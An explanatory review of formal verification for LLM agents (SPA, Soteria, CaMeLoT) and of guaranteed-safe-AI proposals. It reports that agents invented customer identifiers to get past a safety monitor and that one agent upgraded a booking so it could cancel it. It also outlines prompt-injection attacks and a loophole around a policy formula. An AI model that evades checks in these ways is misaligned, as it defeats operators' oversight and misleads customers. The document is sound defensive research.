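CaMeL's interpreter applies its policies one call at a time, so it can stop a task halfway. Because the agent writes its whole program in advance, a tool could check every path through that program before the first call. In 2026 three groups built systems that do this, called SPA, Soteria and CaMeLoT. In each, a language model writes the plan and a conventional program checks it.

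### Rules enforced during execution

The more common approach is to check each action as the agent proposes it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. A rule names an event, a condition to test when it happens, and a response. In outline, this one makes an agent ask before it sends money outside the family:

```
trigger:  before a transfer
check:    recipient is not a family member
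enforce:  ask the user
```

Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. A check takes milliseconds and works on ordinary agents that never write a complete plan.

In tests with a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's hazards, so the perfect score is little evidence that the rules would stop hazards nobody had described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 71 per cent of the hazards.

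These rules check only the next action. In one test, the robot has to fill a mug with water and pour it over a laptop. The rule stops it at the last step, when it is already holding the full mug. Stopping there does no harm, but if an agent cancels a customer's flight and a rule then blocks the replacement booking, the customer is left worse off.

An agent may also try to get around the rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the unsafe actions of customer-service agents. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. The survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of two fairly small models.

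### SPA: labels for secrecy and trust

In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planning model writes one plan for each request and never receives a tool's output. The plan can use six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have a second model read some text, show something to the user, branch on a condition, and loop over a list.

The language leaves out almost all computation. A tool's argument can be a fixed value, a variable, part of a variable, or a list or record made from these, but not a calculation, a text template or a function. A condition can make only one comparison, such as "amount is greater than 500", so a plan that needs two comparisons has to put one condition inside another.

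These limits let the checker determine what a step depends on by reading the names in it. If arguments could contain arbitrary code, the checker would have to either work out what the code does, which no general method can always do, or assume the step depends on all the data the code could reach.

Every value has one label for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. A value made from several others is as secret as the most secret of them and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. Each tool has a policy that sets the most secret data it may receive and the least trustworthy data it may act on. If a call's combined inputs have secrecy *S* and trust *T*, the checker must establish that

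*S* ≤ *S*<sub>max</sub>(tool) and *T* ≥ *T*<sub>min</sub>(tool).

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the Acme invoice in their inbox, and the policy for payments requires trusted data:

| Step | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice in the inbox | Private | Untrusted |
| Have the reading model extract the account number | Private | Untrusted |
| Pay that account | Private data allowed | Trusted data required |

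The checker rejects this plan before the agent opens the inbox. It would reject the plan even if the invoice were genuine, because the labels record where data comes from, not whether it is correct.

The labels also cover decisions. If a plan contains "if the invoice is overdue, email my accountant", SPA treats everything inside the branch as untrusted, even when the user supplied every word of the email. CaMeL can leak a secret through a variable that a branch leaves unchanged. SPA's language prevents this because a plan can set each variable only once and can't use a variable defined inside a branch after that branch ends.

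Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. SPA completed 53 per cent of the tasks with the label checks off and 29 per cent with them on. Four of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks, and none succeeded with them. The checker rejected about 53 per cent of the plans, usually because they passed a tool's untrusted output to a tool that required trusted data.

As with CaMeL's policies, most of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. Most of the benchmark's attacks try to give the agent new instructions, so a normal-looking invoice with a false account number would be a better test of the labels.

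SPA can also store results for later requests. If the agent finds the invoice on Monday and the user asks it on Tuesday to pay, the planning model receives a description of the stored invoice but not its contents, and the invoice keeps the labels it had on Monday. To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. Without label checks, SPA completed 62.5 per cent of them, compared with 65.9 per cent when the planning model could read the stored contents, so hiding the contents made little difference. Turning on the label checks lowered SPA's completion rate to 35.3 per cent.

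In SPA, Girrens and Wang don't let the planning model try again after a rejection, because it could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. Some tasks can't be expressed in SPA's plan language, such as "keep searching until you find it", and even adding up a bill requires a tool or the reading model. The people who deploy SPA also have to write the labels and tool policies, and a wrong policy can let an unsafe plan through.

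### Soteria: tool contracts and three proofs

Labels can't express a rule such as "a customer may cancel only if they haven't yet flown". *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for company policies of this kind. Each tool has a contract with a precondition that must be true before a call and a postcondition that will be true after it. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. Separate policy specifications govern how calls relate to each other.

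One of their examples, slightly simplified here, concerns an airline that allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer hasn't flown. The planning model writes:

```
booking = look_up(id)
hours   = hours_since(booking.created)
if hours <= 24:   cancel(id)
otherwise:        refuse
```

Soteria translates the plan for the program verifier Dafny, which must prove three properties. Let *K* be everything known at a given point in the plan from the conditions and postconditions so far.

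1. **Every call meets its contract.** *K* must imply the precondition of the next call. If "cancel" requires a valid booking number, *K* has to guarantee that "id" is one.
2. **There are no dead ends.** *K* must imply that at least one of the next conditions is true. If the plan said "if hours < 24" and "if hours > 24", it would get stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.
3. **Every possible trace obeys the policy.** A trace is the list of calls the agent makes, with their arguments and results.

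For the rule about flying, the third proof has to establish this formula at every point where the plan can end:

∀*c* ∈ cancel, ∃*f* ∈ check_not_flown: *f* comes before *c*, *f*.id = *c*.id and *f*.result = true.

This rule means that a booking can be cancelled only after a check has confirmed that nobody has flown on it. The plan fails because it omits this check. Soteria sends the broken rule to the planning model, which can revise the plan up to eight times.

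Adding a call to "check_not_flown" isn't enough, because the answer might be false. The plan also has to act on the answer:

```
booking = look_up(id)
unused  = check_not_flown(id)
if not unused:    refuse
hours   = hours_since(booking.created)
if hours <= 24:   cancel(id)
otherwise:        refuse
```

This plan has three paths. Two end in a refusal and contain no cancellation, so they satisfy the formula. On the third, the plan cancels the booking only after the check on that same booking has returned "true". The proof covers every booking and every answer that the tools' contracts allow.

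The finished plan is a guide, and the agent can depart from it. A language model chooses each call and may, for example, look up a second booking that the customer mentions. A monitor checks every call against the same contracts and policies. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent consults the plan to decide what to do next. A stricter mode, which the benchmark runs did not use, allows only the calls in the plan. If the planning model runs out of attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini, 65 of 68 plans passed all the checks.

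He and colleagues compared Soteria with four alternatives, including AgentSpec, on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline: no guard | Airline: AgentSpec | Airline: Soteria | Retail: no guard | Retail: AgentSpec | Retail: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 50% | 60% | 20% | 19% | 35% |
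| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% | 34% | 32% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 26% | 70% | 32% | 30% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% | 46% | 38% | 90% |

With Soteria, no agent broke a rule. Without a guard, agents broke between 11 and 29 on the airline tasks, and with AgentSpec between 7 and 21. He and colleagues adapted AgentSpec themselves, so its results may understate what it can do. The results also show a much milder "verifier tax" than the study in the survey, which suggests that the study's figure of 5 per cent doesn't apply to customer service in general.

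Soteria's biggest gains came partly from telling the agent what to do. On the retail tasks, Opus without Soteria often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one, compared with all of them under Soteria.

The proofs themselves contributed less than the monitor. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

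| Version | GPT-5.4 mini: success | GPT-5.4 mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plus proofs | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Plus reusable sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Plus monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Proving something about a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. In five further runs with GPT-5.4 mini and only three revisions per plan, Soteria averaged 51 per cent and AgentSpec 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4.

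On 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and a command line, the unguarded Opus completed 13, but only 5 of them without a violation. With Soteria it completed 8, all without a violation. A user who doesn't care about the rules would therefore get fewer of these tasks completed with Soteria.

The violation counts also depend on correct specifications, because they are computed with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. A language model drafted the formulas, and He and colleagues checked them against the written policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each benchmark. They still found wrong and missing formulas when they audited the results. The formulas cover only tool calls, so they can't govern what an agent tells a customer.

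In one unguarded run, the agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The airline's policy doesn't permit this, but the agent got full marks on the benchmark. Soteria's eligibility formula accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed a business-class ticket. An agent that upgraded the booking and then looked it up again would satisfy that formula.

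Leaving the translation entirely to a language model would be riskier. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote planning problems that were well formed 96 per cent of the time but correct only 25 per cent. A specially trained model reached 34 per cent, and current models are probably better.

The proofs also assume that tools keep to their contracts. If "cancel" returns a booking that isn't marked as cancelled, the proofs are no longer reliable and Soteria stops the agent, but the call has already happened. Soteria checks only what the tool returns, so it wouldn't detect a tool that reported success and did nothing.

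### CaMeLoT: requiring that something happens

CaMeL's policies can forbid a tool call but can't require one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to add such requirements. Their example is an agent that handles a company's security alerts. It may isolate a computer from the network only after getting approval, and it mustn't leave an incident ticket open.

CaMeLoT states these rules in temporal logic, which describes how things may change over time. In its version, A means "on every path", G "always", F "eventually", X "in the next step" and U "until".

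| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Isolate a computer only after approval | AG(isolate → approved) |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket | AG(open ticket → AF(resolve or escalate)) |
| Don't isolate a computer until a check has confirmed it is the right one | A[not isolate U confirm] |
| Don't isolate a computer immediately after scanning attachments | AG(scan → AX not isolate) |

The second formula requires that whenever the agent opens a ticket, every path from there leads to a step that resolves or escalates it. Suppose a plan opens a ticket and then checks whether the alert is genuine. If it is, the agent isolates the computer and resolves the ticket. If it isn't, the plan ends with the ticket still open. CaMeLoT finds this second path and sends it to the planning model as a reason to revise the plan. A monitor that checks one call at a time would miss this, because each call is acceptable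 on its own.

Requirements of this kind also help against attacks that persuade an agent to do nothing. An idle agent breaks a rule that the computer must eventually be isolated, even though it does nothing prohibited. Soteria can also require later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it.

To check a plan, CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states, one for each step, and labels them with the tools the agent has called and the data it trusts. A model checker called nuXmv then searches the paths through these states. CaMeLoT ignores the content of the plan's conditions and treats either branch as always possible. If a plan opens a ticket "if the alert is genuine" and later resolves it under the same condition, CaMeLoT will consider an impossible path that opens the ticket but never resolves it, and reject a good plan. Soteria keeps track of conditions, so it can avoid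 this mistake.

Nikolaou and colleagues were able to restate 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as formulas. The other six depend on facts available only while the agent is running, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT therefore leaves CaMeL's own checks in place.

CaMeLoT's and CaMeL's checks were compared on plans by Claude Haiku 4.5 for 97 tasks, without attacks and mostly without revisions. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. Of the other 75 plans, both systems passed 42 and blocked 17, CaMeLoT alone passed 9, and CaMeL alone passed 7. If a plan has to pass both, as the design intends, the agent completes 42 of the 97 tasks, or 43 per cent. Revisions might let the agent complete some of the rest.

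To test the new kinds of rule, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan for handling an alert and seven unsafe variants. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the test confirms that the method works but doesn't measure how often agents write unsafe plans like these.

CaMeLoT can also take requirements from the user's request. A language model fills in fixed forms, such as "A must happen before B", and ordinary code turns these into formulas. The model identified exactly the right state-changing actions in 85 of 97 tasks. In the other 12, CaMeLoT could have checked the plan against the wrong requirements.

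"Eventually" in the formula refers only to the plan. CaMeLoT has no tool contracts, so a plan that ends with "resolve the ticket" satisfies the formula even if that call fails when the plan runs.

### Longer plans

SPA's checker visits each step once, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length. One visit is enough because a step's labels don't depend on which earlier branches the agent took.

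CaMeLoT has to track which tools the agent has already called, so each optional call can double the number of combinations it has to check. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that checking a realistic plan still takes much less time than running it, but they report no timings.

Soteria's prover may fail to finish, so it is limited to ten seconds per state of the plan. To keep plans short, He and colleagues prove standard procedures such as cancellation once and then treat each as a single call with its own contract. This reduced the typical plan from 11 states to 8 and raised the share that passed all the checks from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. The proof of the whole plan can use only what each procedure's contract states, so a detail missing from a contract can make a correct plan fail.

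According to Dantas and colleagues, verified systems have handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long programming task may take hundreds. One tool in their survey checked workflows of up to 5,000 steps in under a second, but people had defined those workflows in advance. A programming agent usually has to run a test and read the error before it knows what to change, so it can't write the whole plan at the start.

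Soteria writes and checks a new plan each time the customer replies. Planning typically took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per reply on the airline tasks, and model fees were 1.7 to 6.7 times those of an unguarded agent. Each proof covers only the current plan, and the monitor has to enforce the rules across the whole conversation.

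## Guaranteed safe AI: the proposal to require proofs for general-purpose systems

Soteria can prove that a plan obeys an airline's cancellation policy because the airline's tools and rules are few and written down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should provide comparable guarantees for any AI system capable of serious damage, including general-purpose ones. It calls the family of approaches to providing such guarantees guaranteed safe AI.

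Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in the safety of a general-purpose system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later helped engineers reduce failures to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Chien has a similar concern about flight software. Even the space shuttle's avionics software, which NASA checked very thoroughly, had about one defect in every 10,000 lines.

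### A guarantee in three parts

A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that an output satisfies the specification in that model or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

Suppose an AI system plans the pumping for a town's water tank, which now holds 40 units. In the world model, the town uses between 2 and 5 units an hour. The specification requires the tank to hold between 10 and 100 units at all times. The AI proposes pumping in 4 units an hour for six hours. After *t* hours, the tank holds between 40 + (4 − 5)*t* and 40 + (4 − 2)*t* units, so it stays between 34 and 52 units for all six hours. The verifier can therefore approve the plan without predicting the town's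 exact water use.

If demand leaves the assumed range in at most one six-hour period in a hundred, the guarantee is 99 per cent instead of certainty. But if firefighters start drawing another 12 units an hour and the model doesn't allow for this, the tank will be empty within four hours, even though the proof is still correct under the model's assumption that there are no fires.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest-ranked specification is a complete statement of everything people want in every situation. Few people expect to see one, and the proposal doesn't depend on it. For the verifier, they require at least a method that can calculate how much of the system's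 behaviour remains unchecked.

### What the proposal restricts

Dalrymple and colleagues place almost no restrictions on the AI itself. It can be a neural network that nobody understands, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. JPL's check on Claude's routes and the French satellite verifier worked the same way. This approach avoids verifying a large language model directly.

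The proposal also includes a monitor to check for signs that the world model is wrong and a trustworthy backup to take over if it is, as in run-time assurance. Operators could approve an output for only a limited time, which leaves less to prove. One suggestion does restrict an AI system itself. To automate the proofs, developers could train a model that knows only mathematics and computer science and can only add facts to a library of theorems.

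*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes much stronger restrictions on the AI itself. Powerful AI would consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Powerful computers would run only such code, and drones, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous devices would check for a proof before acting.

| Measure | What it limits |
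|---|---|
| Verifier approves each output | What the AI can cause to happen |
| Approval expires | How long an output can keep having effects |
| Prover trained only on mathematics and computer science | What that AI knows and can do |
| Only proof-carrying code may run | What kind of program the AI can be |
| Devices check for a proof before acting | Which physical actions anyone can take, with or without AI |

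Tegmark and Omohundro expect that these programs generally won't be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would turn them into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a toy example in which a program studied a network that had learned to add, wrote the same method in Python and proved in Dafny that it works for all numbers. Adding is much simpler than holding a conversation, and nobody knows whether a language model's abilities can be written as code that a person or a prover could follow. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need human-level intelligence to explain its own knowledge in this form, and that by then it may be too late.

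Their paper also argues that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. It relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if no proof of safety exists, some allowed situation must be unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

This argument is weaker than it sounds. The theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, so a safe system might have one that is too long for anyone to find. The axioms might also allow an unsafe situation that can't happen in reality. And if the axioms leave something out, as the water model left out fires, a system can have a proof of safety and still be unsafe.

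### Specification: writing down what counts as harm

Chien lists four problems that have limited the use of formal methods on spacecraft: specification, representation, tractability and expertise. All four also affect an AI agent that browses the web, writes code and deals with people.

The specification problem is that engineers need formal descriptions of three things: what they are checking, how it works, and the conditions it must meet. For a planner, these might be its model, its search algorithm and a definition of a valid plan. Writing the last two descriptions takes a lot of work that is mainly useful for the proof. They can also contain mistakes, so someone has to check them too.

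Checking an AI's outputs instead of the AI itself removes the need to describe how a language model works, but engineers still have to state the conditions those outputs must meet. These conditions are easiest to state for code. "The program never reads outside an array" has a precise meaning and applies to almost any program. For browsing, a rule such as "never send a password to a site the user hasn't approved" is workable if the agent's tools can identify passwords and sites.

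Conversation is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Telling someone to stop taking a medicine might save one patient and kill another, so the specification would need a detailed model of medicine and of the person. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

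They could also use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. But an agent trying to reduce complaints might learn to make complaining difficult. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when people or machines aim for it.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on these guarantees, Ammann suggests limiting how much more likely a harmful outcome can be than if the AI had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for harm that would have happened anyway, but someone still has to define "harmful".

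Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them conflict. This could catch many mistakes. But their first point is only a partial answer, because a proof that a model avoids harmful advice requires a precise definition of harm, while developers can train a model on examples to usually avoid such advice without one.

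### Representation: modelling websites and people

Space missions are already hard to represent formally, partly because they involve several time scales at once. But Chien notes that practical problems in space are usually bounded, so engineers rarely need the most general logics. An agent on the open web loses much of this advantage because it can encounter pages and services that nobody knew about when the formal model was written.

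Code is again the easiest part to model, since many programming languages and processors have formal descriptions. People are the hardest, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the AI's output to be safe in every case.

A world model that allows people to do anything can work for a booking agent, whose customers can pay, cancel or hang up. It works badly for advice, because it includes someone who uses a bread recipe's instructions for sharpening a knife to hurt a neighbour, so no recipe would pass verification. To allow the recipe, engineers have to rule out that behaviour or assign it a low probability, which requires predicting what people will do.

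In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects more broadly that formal verification works with complete sets of rules and symbols, which don't exist for physics, chemistry or biology as they occur in the world. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that prominent supporters of verified AI mostly dismiss them.

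In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, objects to the biological examples. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and predicting its effects would also require quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such proofs in biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

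Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This objection is easier to answer because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They also acknowledge that determining whether a molecule is toxic requires data about human cells as well as the laws of physics.

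Supporters of the proposal accept many of the practical objections. They argue that the limited use of formal methods so far is a poor guide to their future use, because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and attackers are becoming more dangerous. Better mathematical ability will help to find proofs and may help to build models, but it won't supply missing measurements.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, and the output is provably safe in the model for *n* steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

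(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If the chance of error is 1 in 1,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of running without error is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. To guarantee 99 per cent over 1,000 steps, the chance of error per step has to be about 1 in 100,000. Engineers might estimate that figure for a water tank from years of records, but it is unclear how they would estimate it for an agent that negotiates with strangers.

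Proponents also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's knowledge could be in a form that nobody can audit. A guarantee also requires a more complete model than an attacker needs, because it has to cover every path to disaster rather than just one.

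Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes these explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to use.

### Tractability: when the search is too large

Proving a property often means searching every possible execution, which is infeasible for many spacecraft systems. Engineers can instead search some of the executions for violations. Chien considers this a more efficient form of testing, but it can't rule out violations. An agent that can call many tools, with almost any text as an argument, has even more possible executions.

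Dividing a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each extra step, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two 20-step proofs have about two million between them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find such divisions as good programmers do, by giving each part of a program a clear job. As with the ten groups of ten variables, this works only if the parts have few effects on each other.

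Another method is to find a certificate, a mathematical object that implies the property and is easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller halves the error *x* at every step. The quantity *x*² then falls to a quarter of its value each time, which shows that the error shrinks from any starting point, without anyone having to follow all the possible paths. Ammann describes training neural networks to find certificates of this kind for systems such as power grids. It is hard to think of a quantity that could serve as a certificate for a conversation.

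Dantas and colleagues found no current method for AI agents that was sound, complete and scalable while preserving the meaning of the requirements and the agent's usefulness. Checking one output at a time reduces the problem, but the guarantee then covers only that output, and only for the period over which the model predicts its effects.

### Expertise: proofs have become much cheaper

Few people know how to do formal verification. Chien notes that world-class experts carried out the model checking for the Curiosity rover. The best-known example of the effort required is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

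AI has changed this difficulty more than the other three. In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof took 11 days of largely autonomous work and 13 million lines of Lean.

A month later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines, an average of about 1.5 million per library.

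Nobody has to read all the proofs. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that an AI can safely write nonsense while looking for a proof, because a small verified program rejects invalid attempts and makes the AI try again. One such checker, for a language called Metamath, has only 300 lines of Python. An expert can concentrate on the checker and on the statement of what the AI has proved.

For the 123 libraries, that statement was simple. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude replaced these samples with proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes at 239 of the test programs' entry points. They show that, within a model of a particular type of processor and of Linux, the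 compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Testing could not come close to establishing this, because there are about 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size. But the proofs don't show that a library gives the right answer, so one that turns every photograph upside down could pass. The seL4 proof established the stronger result that the kernel's code behaves as a detailed specification requires, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable.

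The specification was also unusually easy to obtain, because "doesn't crash" means the same for an image library as for a database, and programmers had already written the tests. But an agent can send a fraudulent email without crashing anything. Although Claude can now do much of the work of proving a statement, proving that more programs don't crash won't produce a definition of harm.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

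Since mid-2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme that tries to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple directed the programme until Ammann took over in spring 2026, and it will end in late 2027.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced nine teams that would work on quantitative guarantees.

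ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In late 2025, just before applications closed, it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

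ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems, but let existing projects finish. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had based the plan on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this had proved false. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely.

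These changes mean that ARIA's programme will provide less evidence on whether a gatekeeper can work for general-purpose AI, which was the most ambitious part of the proposal. ARIA's reason for making them was not that the mathematics had failed.

Since May 2026 the programme has focused on open-source tools for groups of AI agents and on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight security projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* says the teams will work in eight-week sprints so they can revise their goals as AI improves. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists another deadline for proposals at the end of October 2026, so more projects may follow.

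The choice of cybersecurity has a good precedent. In HACMS, an American military research programme, formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter.

ARIA's own results are still preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products.

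Now that proofs take less work to produce, ARIA is also more concerned about mistakes in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann writes that trust comes to depend on these as AI takes over the proofs. The programme therefore funds tools that help people write and audit them, and research on how the people affected can agree on acceptable risks. Ammann also says the benefits still depend partly on how reliable and well-aligned the AI is. An AI that helps draft a specification could leave a loophole in it that a proof checker would not detect.

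### Restricting agents task by task

The strongest argument for restricting an AI system is that it makes the task of specifying safety manageable. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can often define what safety means in context for a single-task AI service, while a general assistant may need a broad definition of harm. A self-driving car can have a rulebook for the conditions it was designed for and a smaller set of core rules for all other conditions. A DNA synthesiser can reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, although the biology makes that rule much harder to verify.

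A company could apply the same idea to its agents. It might write separate specifications for refunds, software updates and ordering supplies, each with its own tools. The same language model could do all three jobs, because the restrictions apply to its outputs. When the company replaces the model, it can reuse each specification and the method for checking it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that spreading the cost over successive models would also give developers less reason to skip safety work.

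Restrictions on separate tasks have to account for data the tasks share. An agent that is allowed to read customer records when handling refunds and to publish text when updating a website could follow both sets of rules and still publish the records.

The argument against requiring proofs is that people want general agents largely for tasks that nobody has specified. Researchers in one project needed a few hours to check their formulas for each set of customer-service policies. If a specification takes three hours to write and check, and the agent saves ten minutes each time it does the task, the specification saves time overall only after 18 uses. That makes it worthwhile for an airline, which will reach that number in a morning, but not for someone who wants help planning a wedding and will never repeat the task that often.

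A specification can also forbid the improvisation that makes an agent useful. A programming agent, for example, has to see an error before it can decide how to fix it. CaMeL's policies stopped nearly half of the banking tasks that its agents would otherwise have completed. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but thinks it would be uncompetitive to do this *instead of* building generally capable AI.

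Tegmark and Omohundro argue that verified code could be just as fast as a neural network, because neural networks are better than ordinary programs at learning but not at running what they have learned. This would apply only to abilities that someone has managed to turn into code.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also proposes a law banning human-level AI that has no quantitative safety bounds, as the law already does for drugs. Developers who obeyed it would not lose customers to less careful rivals in the same country. Rivals abroad would still have an advantage without an international agreement, and ARIA has become less hopeful about getting one in time.

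Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by restricting only actions that are hard to undo. An agent could explore, write drafts and run tests freely on an isolated computer, and would need a proof or a person's approval only to make a payment, release software or delete records. This suits programming well, because developers can discard most of the changes an agent makes. It helps much less with an agent that advises people, because a reply can't be withdrawn once someone has acted on it.
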